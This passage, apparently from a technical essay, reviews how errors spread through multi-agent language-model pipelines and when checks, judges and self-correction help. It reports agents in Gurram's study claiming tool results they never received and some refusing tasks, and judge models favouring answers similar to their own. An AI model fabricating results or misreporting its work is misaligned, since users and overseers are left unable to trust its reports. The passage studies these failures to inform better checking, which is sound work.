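Language models can pass on almost anything in free text, and one response is to prescribe what each stage must pass on. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* compared simple and structured handoffs on multiple-choice questions. In the simple chains, each of three models received the question and the current answer and returned one letter. In the structured chains, a planner answered first, an executor answered after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic saw both before giving the final answer. The outputs had to follow a consistent format and pass validation. All the errors were ones the models made on their own.

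The simple chain with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first two places and GPT-4o in the last got 72% of the programming questions right, although Gemini alone got 99%. GPT-4o must have replaced many right answers with wrong ones. With structured handoffs, the same chain got 98%, and a chain of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 61% to 98%. But on a set of logic questions, none of the eight chains gained as much as four points from structured handoffs, and two did very slightly worse.

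The handoffs don't seem to explain most of the large gains. Claude answered 54% of the programming questions correctly when working alone and 96% as the planner in the structured chains, although a planner receives nothing from an earlier stage. Something else must have raised its accuracy, perhaps the wording of the instructions or the way the software extracted the answers. An experiment that kept the instructions the same and changed only what the models handed over would settle the question.

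The study also concludes that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began in the plan. This is partly because it counts the planner as the origin of the failure whenever all three models get a question wrong, even if the question was too hard for any of them. The "plan" is also just a first answer, which later models can ignore because they have the question too. On the exam questions of AGIEval, GPT-4o's first answers were wrong about 40% of the time, but a chain that continued with Claude and Gemini ended with 9% wrong, so the later models repaired most of the planner's errors. A flawed plan might do more damage if it divided a long job into tasks that later stages could not question.

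Claude as executor turned a wrong answer into a right one in 10.0% of cases and did the reverse in 0.25%. For Gemini in the same role, the figures were 1.3% and 0.25%. These look like shares of all questions. The 10.0% can't be a share of wrong answers, because Claude could not then have repaired nearly as many of GPT-4o's answers as it did. Gemini had fewer errors to repair because, as executor, it followed only Claude or another copy of itself, both much better planners than GPT-4o.

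### Planted errors

When errors occur naturally, researchers can't easily tell how much of the damage came from a handoff and how much from the difficulty of the task. They can separate the two by planting an error and comparing that run with a clean run of the same task.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested agents on AgentProp-Bench, a set of tasks that use simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Gurram's software intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one value in it with a wrong but valid one. For example, an agent that asked for the weather in London would receive Manchester's. The agent could not stop the faulty call, but it could notice the strange result and call the tool again.

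Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the planted value raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. But many agents never made a working tool call, so the error couldn't spread through one. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents solved 277 tasks in that group without the planted value and failed 186 of those, or two thirds, with it.

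The agents seldom repaired the error. Of the 286 answers in the whole experiment that went from right to wrong, 157 did so because the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. In 39 cases the agent refused the task, and in 27 it made up a result.

Making up results was a wider problem, and it shows how a handoff can add something that no earlier stage produced. Across 13 models, between 0% and 42.5% of the altered runs ended with the agent claiming a tool result when it had received no tool output. Gurram traces most of this to the software around the models, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in one go and then accepted the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its runs under this arrangement and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for calling tools.

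A model that makes up results can look robust in such a test. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so the planted value could hardly affect it. Its error rate was about 95% both with and without interference.

### Who decides whether the answer was wrong?

These results depend heavily on the scoring method. Gurram used a program that recomputed the correct tool results and compared them with the agent's calls and reported values. By this measure, the planted value added 22 percentage points to the error rate. When a panel of three language models judged the same 1,085 pairs, the increase appeared to be only 2.5 points. Under a simple text-matching rule, the error rate appeared to fall by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference text.

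Gurram had three annotators label 100 runs and measured the judges' agreement with them using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The text-matching rule scored −0.01 against the annotators' majority label, and the panel of language models scored 0.41. Single language models ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, depending on the model and the wording of its instructions.

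The human annotators were not a reliable standard either. They agreed closely with one another, but like the language models, they had only a description of each task to check answers against, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and not the correct values. Gurram examined the 18 cases in which the scoring program disagreed with the annotators' majority. The recomputed tool results supported the program in 16, the annotators in none, and were ambiguous in two. A judge without the source can confirm little more than that an answer sounds like an answer to the question. The program also has a weakness, because Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data.

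*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026), an earlier version of the work, estimated the probability that a planted error led to a wrong answer at about 0.62. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because whether an error counted as having spread depended partly on whether the text-matching rule had marked the answer wrong.

Automatic judges do better in some settings. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, the judge agreed with the majority of three people on 86 of 100 runs. But agreement on one set of agents may not carry over to another. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that three language-model judges gave failed program fixes more favourable verdicts when the fixes came from stronger coding agents. A study that uses such judges to compare a chain of weak models with a chain of strong ones could therefore miss more errors in the strong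 chain.

### When every stage sees the same error

Later stages can often repair an error if they have a correct copy of the source. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the shared source is wrong. They planted factual errors in questions whose answers require several Wikipedia passages, then ran the questions through six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. They did this with three Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when only one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when the error was in the input that all agents shared.

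The effect of a shared error also depended on how the agents were arranged. When the agents ran on Qwen2.5-14B, the error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with a limited number of feedback rounds.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread from measurements of single agents. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, multiplied these factors along every route through the system, and added the results. If each handoff passes on half of a change, for example, an error that crosses three handoffs arrives with one eighth of its original strength. If the last stage also reads the first stage's output directly, that route adds another half, for a total of five eighths. Forwarding every output to all later stages gives them more chances to notice an error but also adds routes by which it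 can reach the end.

The actual method uses several factors per agent because one kind of error can turn into another, as when a made-up detail leads the next agent off topic. The predictions ranked the conditions fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the route through the agents. The method predicted the size of the effect less well. It predicts how much the text changes, as scored by a language model, and a large change doesn't always make the answer wrong.

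### Passing on the source

The most direct remedy for a lossy handoff is to send evidence along with the conclusion. Yu and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on questions without planted errors. Giving retrieved passages to one agent, selected by their model, raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over giving no passages and used 16% more tokens. That gain is not very surprising, since the questions were written to require those passages. The more useful result is that giving passages to one well-chosen agent can provide much of the benefit of giving them to every agent, with only 55% to 60% as many tokens. The selective method was two points less accurate than giving passages to every agent with one model and four points more accurate with another, but more than two points less accurate with Qwen2.5-14B.

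A less demanding option is to pass on a reference to the source, such as a page number, and let a program check it. Gurram tested a crude check of a similar kind, which withheld an answer if it contained a number that appeared in none of the tool results. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule withheld 62 answers, of which only 24% were wrong, although 56% of the model's answers were wrong overall. (Both percentages rely on the unreliable text-matching method.) The rule withheld correct answers partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as invented figures.

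In the reporting chain, a rule of this kind would also reject a perfect report, because the correct growth rates of 8% and 5% don't appear in the filing any more than the false 15% does. A useful link has to record how a stage derived a number as well as where it found one. For example, it could record that the 15% growth in costs was calculated from 69 divided by 60, which is 1.15, and that the 69 came from a particular line of the filing. Anyone who doubts the 15% can then trace it to the 69 and look up that line.

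A stage can pass on its confidence in the same way, but this only helps if the next stage uses it. In the captioning system that Kästner and colleagues describe, the detector reported low confidence in the blender, but the caption still mentioned one. Gurram's monitoring software recorded words of doubt in the agents' reasoning, but no later step acted on them.

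## When a check improves the result and when it makes it worse

Flagging an output changes the result only if someone acts on the flag, and acting on a false alarm can spoil correct work. Whether a check improves the result on balance depends on five quantities. The stage makes errors at a rate e. The check flags a share d of the wrong outputs (its detection rate) and a share f of the correct ones (its false alarm rate). Flagged outputs go back for rework, which repairs a wrong output with probability r and spoils a correct one with probability b.

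Together, the check and the rework remove errors from a share e·d·r of all outputs and add errors to a share (1 − e)·f·b. The new error rate is

e − e·d·r + (1 − e)·f·b

so the check helps only if e·d·r is greater than (1 − e)·f·b.

Suppose a check flags 70% of wrong outputs (d = 0.7) and 5% of correct ones (f = 0.05), and rework repairs 80% of the flagged wrong outputs (r = 0.8) but spoils half of the flagged correct ones (b = 0.5). If a stage gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, the check flags 70 of them and rework repairs 56. The check also flags 45 of the 900 correct outputs, and rework spoils 22 or 23 of those. The error rate falls from 10% to about 6.7%. If the stage gets only 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong, rework repairs 11 of them but spoils 24 or 25 of the 980 correct ones, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 3.3%.

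The errors a check fixes and the errors it adds balance at an error rate of f·b/(d·r + f·b), which is 0.025/0.585, or about 4.3%. This is the same formula as the ceiling u/(u + r) for a chain with repair, with f·b as the rate of new errors and d·r as the rate of repair. Improving a stage until its error rate falls below this level can therefore make a useful check harmful, even if the check stays the same.

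Most outputs of a decent stage are correct, so false alarms matter more than one might expect. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% lowers the break-even point from 4.3% to 3.4%, while halving the false alarm rate lowers it to 2.2%. If rework never spoils correct work, there is no break-even point and the check can only help. The chance of spoiling correct work, b, is low for an extraction stage that rereads the filing and finds the same number again, and high for one that changes something whenever its output is flagged.

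The chain can also withhold flagged outputs instead of reworking them. The error rate among released outputs is then e(1 − d) divided by e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f), which is below e whenever d is greater than f. For the stage with 2% errors, it is 0.6%, but 63 of every 1,000 outputs have to wait for a person to review them, and 49 of those are correct. So a check that does harm when its flags trigger automatic rework can still be useful for deciding what a person should read.

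### When a check is worth its cost

Even a perfect check can cost more than it saves. In his book *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for when to inspect incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule and its assumptions. Let p be the share of incoming parts that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part. The factory should inspect every part if p is greater than k1/k2, and none if p is smaller.

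The rule is all-or-none because the cost is a straight line. If the factory inspects a share s of the parts, it pays s·k1 for inspection and (1 − s)·p·k2 for later repairs. The sum is p·k2 + s(k1 − p·k2), which either rises or falls all the way from s = 0 to s = 1, so the lowest cost is at one of the ends. (The cost of replacing the defective parts is the same either way.)

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing would have saved money if more than 1 circuit in 100 had been defective. Only 15 in 100,000 were, so the company was spending 30 cents to avoid an expected loss of less than half a cent. With 60 circuits in a set, it wasted almost $18 on each television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking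 would save money if more than 1 transaction in 2,000 had a mistake. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so the store did best by checking every transaction.

Deming's rule assumes that a final test finds every product with a defective part. In the reporting chain, that test may come only when an investor loses money, so k2 has to include the harm done by an error that nobody catches. That harm is much harder to estimate than the cost of repairing a television. The rule also assumes a steady process. Papadakis, who analysed several cases from manufacturing, stresses that the parts must not include batches made while the process was out of control. Deming's goal was to improve the process until inspection could stop, but in several of those cases the factories had to go on inspecting everything.

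AI components rarely have a single error rate, because some inputs are much harder than others. Suppose a perfect check costs $1 and an error that gets through costs $20, so a check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5%. The extraction stage errs on 30% of bad scans, which make up a tenth of the filings, and on 1% of the rest. The average is 3.9%, so applying the rule to all filings together means checking none of them, at an expected loss of $0.78 per filing. Checking only the bad scans reduces this to $0.28, including the cost of the checks. The designer should apply the rule separately to each group of inputs that can be told apart beforehand.

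An imperfect check pays only at a higher error rate than a perfect one would. If a check costs c and an error that gets through costs L, the check pays when L times (e·d·r − (1 − e)·f·b) exceeds c, leaving aside the cost of the rework. With c at $1, L at $20 and the rates from the first example, the error rate must exceed 12.8%, compared with 5% for a perfect check. The stage with 10% errors would still produce better work with the check, but each check would save only $0.67 in losses from errors, less than the $1 it costs.

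### Two or more reviewers

A designer who doesn't trust one reviewer can add another, but then has to decide what happens when they disagree. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied this problem for organisations that choose projects and sometimes accept bad ones or reject good ones. In what they call a hierarchy, every level must approve a project. In a polyarchy, any one decision maker can approve a project, even if another has turned it down.

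Suppose n reviewers each have detection rate d and false alarm rate f, and their errors are independent. If all must approve, a wrong output gets through with probability (1 − d)^n, and the reviewers reject a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If one approval is enough, a wrong output gets through with probability 1 − d^n, and the reviewers reject a correct one with probability f^n. The table uses the same rates as before, and its last three columns give the error rate after rework for stages with initial error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%.

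| Rule | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | From 2% | From 10% | From 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Two, both must approve | 9% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 11.6% |
| Two, either may approve | 51% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 6.2% | 18.3% |
| Three, majority decides | 22% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.4% |

Requiring both reviewers to approve an output works well for a stage that is often wrong, but it makes a good stage much worse. Accepting an output when either reviewer approves lets through half the wrong outputs, but it is the better rule for a stage with few errors because it almost never sends correct work back. It also requires less reviewing. For a stage with 10% errors, the second reviewer reads only the 11.5% of outputs that the first rejected, instead of the 88.5% that the first accepted.

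A majority of three reviewers makes fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later worked out, in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when each additional evaluation costs something. All these figures assume independent errors, which is risky with language models.

### Models that check their own work

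The easiest way to add a check is to have the model review its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review, all without outside information. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% on school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, though on a sample of only 200.

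Earlier studies had reported large gains, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop. This makes the false alarm rate zero, so rework can't spoil a correct answer. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would achieve most of that gain. The questions have five options, so guessing among the remaining ones each time an answer is marked wrong would fix half the errors within two attempts, bringing accuracy to 87.9%.

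Those models date from 2023, and newer ones do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task, again without outside feedback, in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They reported the share of all questions on which the second pass turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the share on which it did the reverse. These shares are the two sides of the condition, e·d·r and (1 − e)·f·b, but they don't give d and f separately. In the table, SAT is a logic puzzle in which the model looks for values that make a formula true, and BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that the rates at which a model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones don't depend on how many errors it makes.

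| Model and task | Wrong at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 65.4% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open questions | 64.7% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 65.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 16.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 12% |

The first three started with almost the same error rate, but the second pass raised Mistral's accuracy by 30 percentage points and lowered Claude Haiku's by half a point. The main difference seems to be the task. Solving a SAT puzzle is hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution by putting the values into the formula. On these puzzles, the second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of the answers. Within BBEH, too, the gains tended to be larger on subtasks whose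 answers are easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65, based on two language models' ratings of verifiability).

A gain doesn't always mean that the model noticed its errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% on a second pass, but it also abandoned about three quarters of the answers it had right. Because 89% of its first answers were wrong, almost any change was likely to help. With five options, switching every answer at random would improve the expected result whenever the error rate was above 80%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, so the second pass was no longer a useful check, and the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

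Stav and colleagues compared two passes with one, so a simpler method might achieve some of the gain. Huang and colleagues had made two objections of this kind to earlier work. First, when several copies of a model debated maths problems, they reached 83.0% after nine responses, but a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Second, in a writing task that required certain words, self-correction seemed to help because the review prompt explained the requirements better than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues moved that explanation into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and dropped to 75.1% after correcting itself.

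A model may also overlook an error because it wrote the error itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors on average, although they corrected the same errors when these came from an outside source. The models evidently knew enough to catch the errors, so showing the work to a fresh copy of the model, as someone else's, might be an easy way to raise d.

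### Detection and false alarm rates of model checkers

Using a separate model as the checker lets researchers measure d and f directly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports that a language model judging answers to maths problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, so d = 0.66 and f = 0.16. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers measured its high detection rate on errors they had created artificially, and real ones may be harder to spot.

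Detection and false-alarm rates also depend on what the checker is asked to look for. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on chains of reasoning with a missing step. The models flagged 31% of these chains when given a general prompt and 79% when the prompt listed types of error. With either prompt, they also flagged 20% of sound chains. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% and false alarms to 50%. The choice of prompt made little difference for contradictions and invented facts.

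Here are the break-even error rates for these checkers, if rework repairs 80% of the flagged errors and spoils half of the correct outputs it receives:

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example at the start | 70% | 5% | 4% |
| Language model, maths answers | 66% | 16% | 13% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, maths answers | 98% | 39% | 20% |
| Omissions, general prompt | 31% | 20% | 29% |
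| Omissions, list of error types | 79% | 20% | 14% |
| Omissions, targeted prompt | 90% | 50% | 26% |

The checker that misses almost no errors needs a higher stage error rate to be useful than the checker that misses a third of them. With any of the measured checkers, automatic rework would make a stage with a 10% error rate worse. This result depends heavily on b, the share of correct outputs that rework spoils. If b were only a tenth, the break-even error rate for the first maths checker would drop from 13% to 3%. Reducing b can therefore improve results more than using a better checker.

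Both d and f change when the stage being checked improves. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The models detected a smaller share of the errors in answers written by stronger models. They also rejected correct answers more often on hard problems than on easy ones. The models were small or are now old (the largest open ones had about 70 billion parameters), but research on self-correction has found a similar pattern. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, perhaps because strong models make fewer shallow mistakes.

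Suppose a better model halves a stage's error rate from 10% to 5%, but the remaining errors are subtler, so the check's detection rate drops from 70% to 40%. The break-even error rate rises from 4.3% to 7.2%, and a check that used to help now raises the error rate from 5% to 5.8%. At the old detection rate, the check would still have lowered the error rate slightly, to 4.6%. A check tuned for the old model therefore needs to be measured again after an upgrade.

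### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A checker can be very accurate overall and still fail on the cases that the component it checks got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

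Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors, but so did accurate models, even unrelated ones. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two good models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same error. Even so, a model that marks answers by comparing them with its own will accept a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

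Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They scored two models' similarity by how much more their answers overlapped than chance would predict given their accuracies. Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from 39 models. Models more similar to a judge got higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since good models resemble good judges, but a clear relationship remained for every judge after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

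Suppose an author model and a checker each choose correctly between two options 90% of the time, and the chain withholds the answer when they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, so the checker catches 90% of the author's errors and 1.2% of the released answers are wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers, which had to pick the better of two responses. At that correlation, the share of questions on which both models are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.8%. The checker is now wrong on 48% of the author's errors, so its detection rate is 52%, and 5.3% of the released answers are wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. A test of the checker on a general set of questions would not reveal the problem. (The false alarm rate falls too,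 from 10% to 5.8%, because more of the checker's errors land on questions that the author also gets wrong.)

Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how independent they are. The correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about as high as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. Between a leading model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07, which would give a detection rate of 84% in the same calculation. The gain would be smaller in practice because the open-weight judges were less accurate.

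Voting doesn't remove shared errors either. By a standard formula, n votes with a correlation of ρ between each pair carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. At ρ = 0.42, nine votes are equivalent to 2.1 independent votes, and a hundred to 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found nearly the same in data. Nine judges from seven model families, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully beat the best single judge. Mixing different kinds of model helps more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83 on one set of comparisons.

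In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Giving weak models as much weight as strong ones probably explains some of the gap, but the models also picked the same wrong option 87% of the time when they failed. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

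Before replacing a checker, a designer should find out whether it shares the errors of the model it checks or is lenient with every model. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, tests this by giving each checker only wrong answers, hiding which model wrote them, and comparing how often the checker accepts its own errors with how often it accepts those of other models.

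### More checks or different evidence

Shared errors also limit how much a series of checks can help. In Han's model, an answer must pass every check, half of the answers start out wrong, and a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. If the checks erred independently, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, only 95.3% would be right.

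Later checks catch a smaller share of wrong answers because the wrong answers that pass earlier checks are the most deceptive. The first check accepts 30% of wrong answers, the second accepts 51% of those that remain, and the fifth accepts 74% of those that reach it. Han tested the theory only on artificial data, and this version of it assumes that no check rejects a correct answer. Han shows that if checks do reject correct answers, adding more of them can eventually lower the share of correct answers among those accepted, even when the first check helps.

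If every check misses the same errors, adding more such checks cannot bring the error rate below a certain level. Suppose 10% of a stage's outputs are wrong and every available checker misses the same fifth of those errors. Even if the checks caught all the other errors and raised no false alarms, 2.2% of the accepted outputs would still be wrong. Lowering this figure requires a checker with different weaknesses or different evidence.

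*HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether language models could spot invented citations. Three models caught 66% to 73% of those produced by another language model run, the hardest kind for all three. In one comparison of two models, both missed the same 30 invented entries. *HALLMARK* suggests that catching these may require looking them up in outside databases, a check that doesn't depend on whether a reference sounds plausible.

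Running a program provides another kind of evidence. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), language models translated reasoning problems into logic programs. They averaged 54.6% accuracy with a single attempt and 78.0% when they could revise the program. DeepSeek V3 needed more than five revisions on average. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the extra attempts. Running the program also may not reveal that the model misread the problem, because a program that solves the wrong problem can still run without errors.

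For the reporting chain, the simplest outside evidence is the filing. Without the filing, a reviewer's d and f depend on what it has learned about companies in general.

A check that uses outside evidence can still be a bad one. Gurram's rule withholds answers containing numbers that don't appear in the tool results. If the text-matching scores are roughly right, the rule was about four times as likely to flag a correct answer as a wrong one. With the repair and spoiling rates used above, reworking the answers it flagged would help only if the stage was wrong more than 70% of the time.

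## Where in the chain to check, and how finely

An early check can stop an error before other stages build on it, while a late check covers errors from every stage but may miss those that have changed form along the way. In the reporting chain, for example, the erroneous 69 has become a paragraph about soaring costs by the final stage.

The better place for a check depends on where errors arise and how quickly they become hard to detect. Suppose that among 100 reports, 10 contain an extraction error and 3 others contain an error from a later stage. A check right after extraction that detects 90% of the extraction errors finds 9. A check at the end that detects half of the extraction errors and 70% of the later ones finds about 7. But if a better model cuts the extraction errors to 3, the early check finds fewer than 3 and the end check finds between 3 and 4. Even then, when the early check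 finds an error, only one stage has to run again.

### Inspection on a production line

*Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) examined this choice in factories, varying both where to inspect and what share of items to inspect at each point. It showed that the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item or none at each point, for the same reason as in Deming's rule.

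For a line with 48 stages, that still leaves 2^48 possible plans, about 280 trillion. But if inspections are perfect, every item that leaves one is sound, so the cost of the stretch between two neighbouring inspections depends only on where they are. There are only about 1,200 such stretches. Dynamic programming can then find the cheapest plan up to each stage from the cheapest plans up to earlier stages.

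In *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, Trippi (1968) worked through a hypothetical production line of this length, with figures meant to be typical of electronics assembly. Each operation costs $0.20, causes a repairable defect in 5% of units and ruins another 2%. A defective unit that leaves the factory costs $20.

| Inspections | After stage | Cost per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $19,386 |
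| 1 | 48 | $4,548 |
| 2 | 22, 48 | $3,775 |
| 4 (cheapest) | 10, 21, 34, 48 | $3,580 |
| 8 | about every sixth | $3,662 |

The inspection at the end brings most of the saving, but by then 62% of the units are beyond repair and the factory has carried out all 48 operations on them. Adding three earlier inspections avoids much of this waste and cuts the cost by another 21%. The exact positions hardly matter, since four ways of spacing six inspections differed in cost by less than 0.1%. When Trippi made each operation more expensive than the one before, the cheapest plan had 18 inspections, spaced more closely towards the end of the line.

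In this model, an inspector at the end finds a defect from the first stage as easily as one from the last, so the main reason to inspect early is to avoid wasting work on a ruined unit. Trippi mentions an exception, a defect that is easy to test for until the outer casing goes on and impossible to test for afterwards. This is common in a chain of language models, because the prose around the figures hides errors in them.

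The model also assumes perfect inspectors and independent defects with known rates. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed for imperfect inspection and found that the best policy at a stage usually, but not always, still divides into one range where inspection is worthwhile and one where it isn't. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, found that an inspector's average error rates can change the best number and positions of inspections, but that variation around those averages made little difference.

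A designer of an agent workflow rarely knows the defect rates. *Sherlock* (2025), a system for running such workflows, plants faults at individual steps and measures their effect on the final output to estimate where checks are most needed. It then checks only selected steps, because checking every step takes too many resources and checking only the last one lets early errors spread. Planting faults shows how much damage an error at a given step does, but the designer also needs to know how often errors occur there.

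### How quickly errors become hard to find

Singh and Pawar measured how detection changes along a chain with the same four stages as the reporting chain. For each of 140 questions about real company filings, they altered two or three figures right after the extraction stage produced them, 346 in all. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

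Two detectors then checked the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, prompted to act as a forensic auditor but not given the filing. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with reference values and allowed a 1% difference.

| Output of | GPT-4o | Program with reference values | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Computation | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
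| Writing | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first handoff, where the computation stage turned raw figures into growth rates and ratios. The review stage made little difference because it mostly approved the text it received.

Singh and Pawar also tried other models right after extraction, where the errors are easiest to see. The share of errors detected ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All the models with results broken down by error type caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts. A percentage that is 10 points off often looks absurd, whereas a cost figure that is 15% off can look normal. They did not test Qwen on the later stages, but they project from GPT-4o's decline that even Qwen would find only 60% to 65% of the errors after the review stage.

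The study gives no false alarm rate for GPT-4o, so we can't tell whether these detection rates would make it a useful check. A model that flagged half of all figures at random would also find about half of the planted ones. Detection may also have declined partly because the writing stage left out some of the planted figures. In a later run without any checks, only 66% of the planted figures were still in the text after that stage.

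### Checks at every handoff

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four stages of the chain and compared three arrangements. The first had no checks. The second had a check at the end, which could report errors but not correct them. The third had a check after each of the first three stages, which gave the next stage a correction for each wrong figure. All the checks used a program that compared figures with reference values, this time with a tolerance of 2%.

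| | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their experiment can't support this, because the arrangements differed in more than timing. The experiment compares checks whose findings reached a later stage with an end check whose findings reached nobody. The end check couldn't change the report, so the 2.3-point difference between using it and using no check must be chance.

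A fair test of timing would let the end check delete or correct the errors it finds. The first experiment gives a rough idea of the result. Its program with reference values still found 67.1% of the errors after the review stage. If an end check had found and deleted that share of the 60.7% left in the unchecked reports, about 20% would have remained, which is not far from 16.2%. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different models. Deleting a number is also easier than repairing the sentences around it.

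The design also favours early checks because every error entered the chain right after extraction. The main advantage of an end check is that it can catch errors from later stages, and here there were none. And a program that already holds the right answers makes the extraction stage unnecessary, whereas a real check would have to read the filing and would make some errors of its own.

Singh and Pawar seem to count an error as surviving only if the planted number itself appears in the report, so a report that dropped the 69 but kept the 15% would be counted as error-free.

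### What each check contributed

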